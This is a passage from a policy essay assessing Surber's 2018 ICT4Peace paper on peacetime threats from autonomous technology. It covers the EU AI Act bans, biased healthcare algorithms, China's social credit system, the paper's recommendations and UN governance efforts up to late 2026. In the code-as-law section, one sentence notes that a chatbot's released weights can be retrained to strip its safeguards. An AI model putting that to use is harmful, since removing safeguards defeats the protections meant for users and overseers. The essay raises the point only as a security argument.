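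The European Union has since banned some of the practices Surber described. Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited eight kinds of AI use since 2 February 2025. According to Modulos, a compliance company, these include crime prediction based purely on profiling, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence to justify the ban on crime prediction, an argument Surber also made.

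In July 2026 the EU amended the act. The amendment kept all the bans already in force and added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The proposals under negotiation that spring concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and certain non-consensual images. The EU also delayed a set of duties for "high-risk" systems, which the act permits under conditions such as human oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties will apply to the uses listed in the act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Some people took the amendment as a general delay, a reading the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls misleading.

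| Practice | Position in the EU, December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions for serious crimes |
| Predicting crime by an individual purely from a profile | Banned |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Banned |
| Social scoring that leads to disproportionately harmful treatment | Banned |
| Searching for a face in recorded footage | Allowed; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
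| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | Allowed; high-risk duties from December 2027 |

Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes that the bans still let police use live facial recognition in cases such as terrorism. Crime prediction remains legal if it supports a human assessment already based on facts about a person's involvement in a crime. The ban on live recognition would not have covered the Detroit search either, because the police used a picture taken earlier. The act also does not apply to police in Russia or China, the two countries whose cameras Surber cited.

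### Scarce resources

Surber's third threat is that people might let software decide whose lives society should protect and whose it could sacrifice when there isn't enough for everyone. She claims that economic and environmental trends are making the planet's resources scarce, and that people might lack the nerve to make these decisions themselves. A health insurer's system could use patients' data to determine who receives a treatment. She adds that it might also use a government rating of each citizen, such as China's "Citizen Score". Such a rating could eventually inform decisions meant to limit the size of the population.

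Surber concedes that the health insurance example may be dystopian. In her newspaper version of the argument, she more bluntly imagines software deciding whether "superfluous" people live or die. Her main source, the working paper that Helbing co-wrote, is a warning about how not to use autonomous systems in a crisis. The step from rating citizens to limiting their number is speculation, and Surber cites no government or insurer in either article that planned anything of the kind.

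She also misunderstood the Chinese system, as many Western commentators did at the time. Her source was a 2015 *Computerworld* article on a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union. In the newspaper, she wrote that China would introduce the score nationwide in 2020, but it did not. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, describe a fragmented collection of records and blacklists that dealt mainly with companies and relied less on advanced technology than foreigners assumed. Some cities did score residents. Rongcheng started everyone at 1,000 points and added or deducted points for things like volunteering and traffic offences. The credit score that many Chinese people knew best, Sesame Credit, came from a private company.

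China's social credit system still hurts people. Courts keep a national blacklist of those who fail to comply with a judgment, often an order to pay a debt, and people on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Chinese officials reported that by the end of 2018 the blacklists had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy a plane ticket. A penalty for ignoring a court is very different from a score of a person's value to the state, but it shows how easily a government can connect a database to everyday life. Surber's other two examples are even less like such a score, since India's Aadhaar is an identity number and Britain's "Karma Police" was a programme for monitoring web use.

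Surber's idea about medical treatment has turned out to be more realistic. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and used this as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias came from using cost to measure need, not from any intention to rank people by their worth.

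A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is closer still to Surber's scenario. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. They alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. The company replied that the program was only a guide and that its coverage decisions followed the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed.

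The families also alleged that the program was wrong 90% of the time, because patients won about nine in ten of their appeals. That figure is unreliable as an error rate because, by the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than the rest. Better evidence comes from Ross and Herman (2023), who found in the STAT article *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm* that managers wanted patients' stays to remain within 1% of the program's prediction. If so, an employee formally made each decision but had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction. This is very close to the avoidance of responsibility that Surber associates with the word "autonomous", although the motive here was a private company's wish to save money, rather than the planetary shortage or government rating she imagined.

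### Fraud and chatbots

Surber's list leaves out ordinary crime. She discusses AI in cyber operations mainly as a military matter, but the fake voices and faces she described have also been used for theft. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. She also didn't foresee how many people would choose to get information from chatbots. Hundreds of millions now talk to general-purpose ones every week, and as Hackenburg and colleagues note, some of those conversations are about politics and can change people's views. In tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed reports that most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made.

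## Its citations, its recommendations and UN action, 2018 to 2026

### Who has cited the paper

The only confirmed citations of Surber's 2018 paper are her own. She cites it twice in her April 2019 follow-up, *Managing the risks and rewards of emerging and converging technologies*. In one footnote she recommends it as an in-depth analysis of the weapons talks, and in another she refers readers to its pages on peacetime threats for more examples.

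The paper's entry in the University of Zurich's repository recorded 153 views between July 2020 and November 2025, or two to three a month, and shows no citation count. The entry has no file attached, so the view count excludes anyone who downloaded the paper directly from ICT4Peace's website. The foundation still included the paper in a list of its work on AI and autonomous weapons in September 2025.

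Some publications on related subjects don't cite Surber's paper. Kavanagh's *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (2019) surveys efforts to govern cyber security, AI, biotechnology and space technology, but none of its 187 notes cites Surber. Raine Sagramsingh's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2018), a paper from a Washington internship programme for engineers, discusses the same confusion over "autonomy" and "intelligence" as Surber's paper, and the same IDSIA definition, but Surber isn't among its 47 references.

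*Sleepwalking Into a Brave New World*, Hogan's 2021 thesis for the Canadian Forces College, doesn't cite Surber either. Surber had complained that some commentators treated autonomous weapons as inevitable, and one of her examples was the roboticist Ronald Arkin's prediction that armies would eventually use autonomous robots in war. Hogan quotes the same prediction to support the view that these weapons are inevitable.

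Three works are a small sample, and a diplomat can use a briefing paper without citing it. ICT4Peace also had other ways to reach delegates. It reported on the GGE's second session of 2018, in August, and on the March 2019 meeting, and its list includes a panel talk at a side event in 2019. But none of this shows that the paper changed anyone's mind, so there is no good reason to credit Surber with later events that match her advice.

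### The 2019 follow-up

Surber's 2018 paper looked for harms from autonomous technology that the GGE was ignoring. In 2019 she was more concerned with what happens when several technologies combine. AI and robotics can automate steps in the design of a pathogen, for example, and a 3D-printed drone could then spread it. Quantum computers might break the encryption that protects military networks, and a cyberattack on a nuclear power's command or warning systems could start a nuclear war by accident. She concluded that regulating nuclear, biological, cyber and autonomous weapons in separate "silos" might no longer work.

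This argument is better supported than the equivalent passage in the 2018 paper, which based the link between AT and biological weapons on an interview with Helbing. In 2019 Surber cited a SIPRI conference paper instead. She also dropped 5G radiation, the weakest item on her earlier list.

The other change concerns whose security matters. Surber thought the GGE was mainly considering threats to state sovereignty, while the new technologies also affected individuals directly, through their data, their privacy and the information they received. She cites a reported plan to give IBM the medical records of 61 million Italians, and aid programmes that require refugees to hand over biometric data. She also points out that medical AI may work badly for people in poor countries, because developers train it mostly on data from patients elsewhere. Some of her other examples are only loosely related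 to peace and security, such as her worry that people with health monitors will trust the device over how they feel.

She also now suggested permanent groups of scientific experts for different weapons or technologies, instead of one UN body. These groups would brief diplomats and regularly discuss with each other how their fields were converging. She had also become warier of companies. In 2018 she had collected ethical principles from IBM, DeepMind and Microsoft and suggested combining them with others. A year later, she asked whether such principles were "ethical washing", and objected that companies were deciding on limits to basic rights that would once have needed a parliament's approval.

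Surber's rejection of bans is the least convincing part of the follow-up. She argues that criminalising a technology also prevents its good uses, and that people who feel insecure will misuse whatever tools they have, so education should aim to reduce the wish to do harm. But states can ban a weapon without criminalising the technology behind it. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, doesn't prohibit making vaccines. Teaching ethics to schoolchildren, as she recommends, may well be worthwhile, but it would take decades to affect how armies behave.

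### Code as law

Surber's concern about parliaments goes back to chapter 8 of the 2018 paper, where she borrows an argument from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig that software regulates what people can do online, much as a constitution regulates a society. The internet's original code moved data without checking its content or sender, which made online behaviour hard to control. But programmers can build systems that identify users and rate content, and whether those systems protect privacy depends on the programmers' incentives. Surber concludes that code reflects a choice of values, so the public should have a democratic say over any software that could interfere with people's privacy or physical safety.

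The premise is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that legislators should approve the code. Parliaments regulate cars without voting on engine designs. They set standards for safety and emissions, and inspectors test whether the cars meet them. Legislators can treat software the same way, as the EU has with its AI Act. A vote on a particular program would be out of date after the next update. It isn't clear how far Surber wants to go. She writes of bringing code into the legislative process, but the institution she proposes, a state department or minister for AI, would mainly keep officials and programmers in regular contact.

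She also says that AI systems' source code needs to be open source, so that it is available for political discussion. Open source normally means that other people may reuse and modify the code, which is more than public scrutiny requires. The bigger problem is that source code reveals fairly little about a system that has learned from data. It shows how the programmers built the model and what they trained it to predict, but the model's response to a particular face or sentence depends mostly on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it acquires in training. Two police forces could train the same code on different photographs and get systems that make very different mistakes. Nobody could have found Tay's Nazi slogans in Microsoft's code, because they came from Tay's users.

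Source code can still be useful. Anyone who read the code of the American hospital software that favoured white patients could probably have seen that it predicted cost rather than illness. But researchers needed the patients' records to find out how much this disadvantaged Black patients. Publishing a model's weights would let outsiders test it but wouldn't necessarily explain the results.

Surber recognises that her demand raises questions about property rights, but she doesn't discuss the security risks. An enemy who had the targeting software of an autonomous weapon could look for camouflage that fools it, and criminals could copy a cyber weapon. Anyone who has a chatbot's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Supporters of open code reply that secrecy is a poor defence and that outsiders find flaws the makers have missed. That argument works well for encryption, where the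 method can be public because security depends on a secret key, but a targeting model has no such key.

Kavanagh suggests a middle course in which technology companies give independent, publicly funded researchers safe access to their data. A similar arrangement would suit military and police software better than publication. Inspectors could examine the code, weights and test results in confidence, then report to parliament on whether the system was fit for use.

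### The eight recommendations

Surber ends the 2018 paper with eight things that ICT4Peace "would welcome":

1. a UN body to discuss the security effects of emerging technologies, set principles for responsible research and ensure compliance;
2. international talks on autonomous cyber weapons and on autonomous weapons in policing;
3. a combined UN policy position on emerging technologies, peace and security;
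4. a public discussion of the comparison between humans and machines, and perhaps new terms to replace "AI" and "autonomy";
5. a permanent link between technology experts and national policymakers, such as a minister for AI;
6. a debate about property rights in the source code of AI systems;
7. more involvement of civil society, companies and universities in questions of human control;
8. a constant dialogue between technical experts and the public, with university courses to help technologists explain their work.

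None of the eight recommendations mentions disinformation, profiling or the rationing of scarce resources. In her conclusion, Surber asks for a fixed body of UN experts on peacetime threats and another on emerging technologies in general. The final list includes only one such body, and its description doesn't mention peacetime.

The last five recommendations are mostly for people to talk to one another, so it's hard to say whether anyone has met them. The one on ministers for AI is easier to check. The United Arab Emirates already had such a minister when Surber was writing, and Canada appointed one in May 2025.

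### A UN body for technology

Surber wanted the UN body she proposed to cover fields as different as AI and nanotechnology, with tasks ranging from hosting discussions to ensuring that researchers followed the rules. She didn't explain who would inspect laboratories or what would happen if a government refused to admit inspectors.

The UN became more active on technology soon after the paper came out. In May 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres published a disarmament agenda. He launched a panel on digital cooperation in July and issued a strategy on new technologies in September. The strategy is the closest match to the combined policy position Surber wanted, but it guided the UN's own staff and agencies and didn't commit governments to anything. Kavanagh worked on the strategy and developed some of that work further in her own paper, whose notes don't cite Surber.

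In August 2025 the General Assembly created two institutions for AI in resolution 79/325. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report that is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups discuss the panel's findings and share experience. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither institution can make binding rules, inspect a company or penalise anyone, and both are limited to non-military uses of AI.

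The panel provides some of what Surber asked for. It can study disinformation, profiling and software that rations medical care, but it has to leave out weapons, and she wanted a single body because the same technology is behind both the weapons and the peacetime threats. A body with the power to ensure compliance would meet much more resistance than the panel has. In February 2026, the United States voted against even the appointment of the panel's members.

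On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Surber had proposed such oversight in 2018, and the UN's leader still had to ask for it eight years later.

### Cyber weapons, policing and the Geneva talks

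Surber suggested that the GGE on LAWS could also address autonomous cyber weapons, but governments kept discussing cyber security and autonomous weapons separately. As Kavanagh describes, the General Assembly's disarmament committee agreed in December 2018 to create two groups on cyber security, one open to every state and one with 25 members. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, and in July 2025 a successor to the open group agreed on a permanent UN forum.

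In the weapons talks, cyber security came up mainly as a precaution. The parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles in November 2019. Under one of them, states should consider protecting new weapons against hacking and false data. They should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, which partly addresses Surber's complaint about non-state actors.

Another of the principles is that policymakers should not "anthropomorphize" the technology. The GGE included it in a first list of principles at the August 2018 session, on which ICT4Peace reported. The principle closely resembles Surber's warning about using human words for machines, but there is no evidence that the delegates took it from her, and Israel made much the same point to the GGE that year for its own reasons.

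Surber had suggested that the Human Rights Council, a UN body made up of states, address policing. In October 2022 the council commissioned a study of the human rights implications of new technologies, but only in the military domain. The Human Rights Committee, a separate group of independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, came closer to what she wanted. In October 2018 it wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons, "either in times of war or in times of peace", unless they had established that this was compatible with the right to life. Its wording covers the police, but the committee was interpreting an existing treaty and couldn't impose a new ban.

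The GGE made slow progress. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Kavanagh notes that four of the five permanent members of the Security Council had reportedly rejected negotiations on new law. The General Assembly, which can decide by majority, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. It also held consultations on the subject in New York in May 2025.

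Delegates kept pressing for a definition, although Surber had advised them to stop. By 2025 the GGE was working with a draft description of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human intervening in those tasks. This describes what the weapon does rather than how its software works, so it shouldn't become outdated as quickly as Surber feared.

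On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

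Afsah, in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security*, doubts that states will give up the advantages of AI by treaty. He repeats the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's example of submarines in the First World War, which led to urgent calls for new law. States eventually settled for a statement that submarines had to obey the existing rules. The Geneva text could end the same way, particularly as IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons under the first of the 2019 principles.

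### One body or several

The limits of the UN's scientific panel support Surber's case for a single body. The panel could study a drone that police use to attack people, but not the same drone when an army uses it. The CCW can deal only with the army's use.

Sagramsingh reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons need different rules, and that people who call machine learning, computer vision and other fields "AI" never assess the effects of each one separately. She wants separate discussions of the technologies and of the humanitarian and security problems they cause. Kavanagh would broaden the existing UN groups, partly by letting companies and researchers contribute more to their work.

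Keeping the forums separate has practical advantages. Each has a mandate that governments have already accepted and delegates who know the subject. An expert on the law of targeting may have nothing useful to add about nanotechnology. Separate talks also make a deadlock in one forum less likely to delay the other. The cyber groups reached agreement in 2021 and 2025, while the GGE had still not agreed on whether to negotiate binding rules on weapons. If a single forum had handled both subjects by consensus, a state that opposed rules on weapons could have held up the cyber agreement too.

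Kavanagh doesn't think the existing system works well. She calls the response to new technologies "lackluster" and puts much of the blame on competition between powerful states. Few of them are willing to restrict technologies that might give them an advantage, and merging the forums wouldn't make them more willing.

Surber's 2019 proposal avoids most of these difficulties. Her expert groups could each advise a separate negotiation and still warn one another when, for example, progress in AI made biological weapons easier to build. The UN's scientific panel could do part of this work for AI, but its current mandate excludes military questions.
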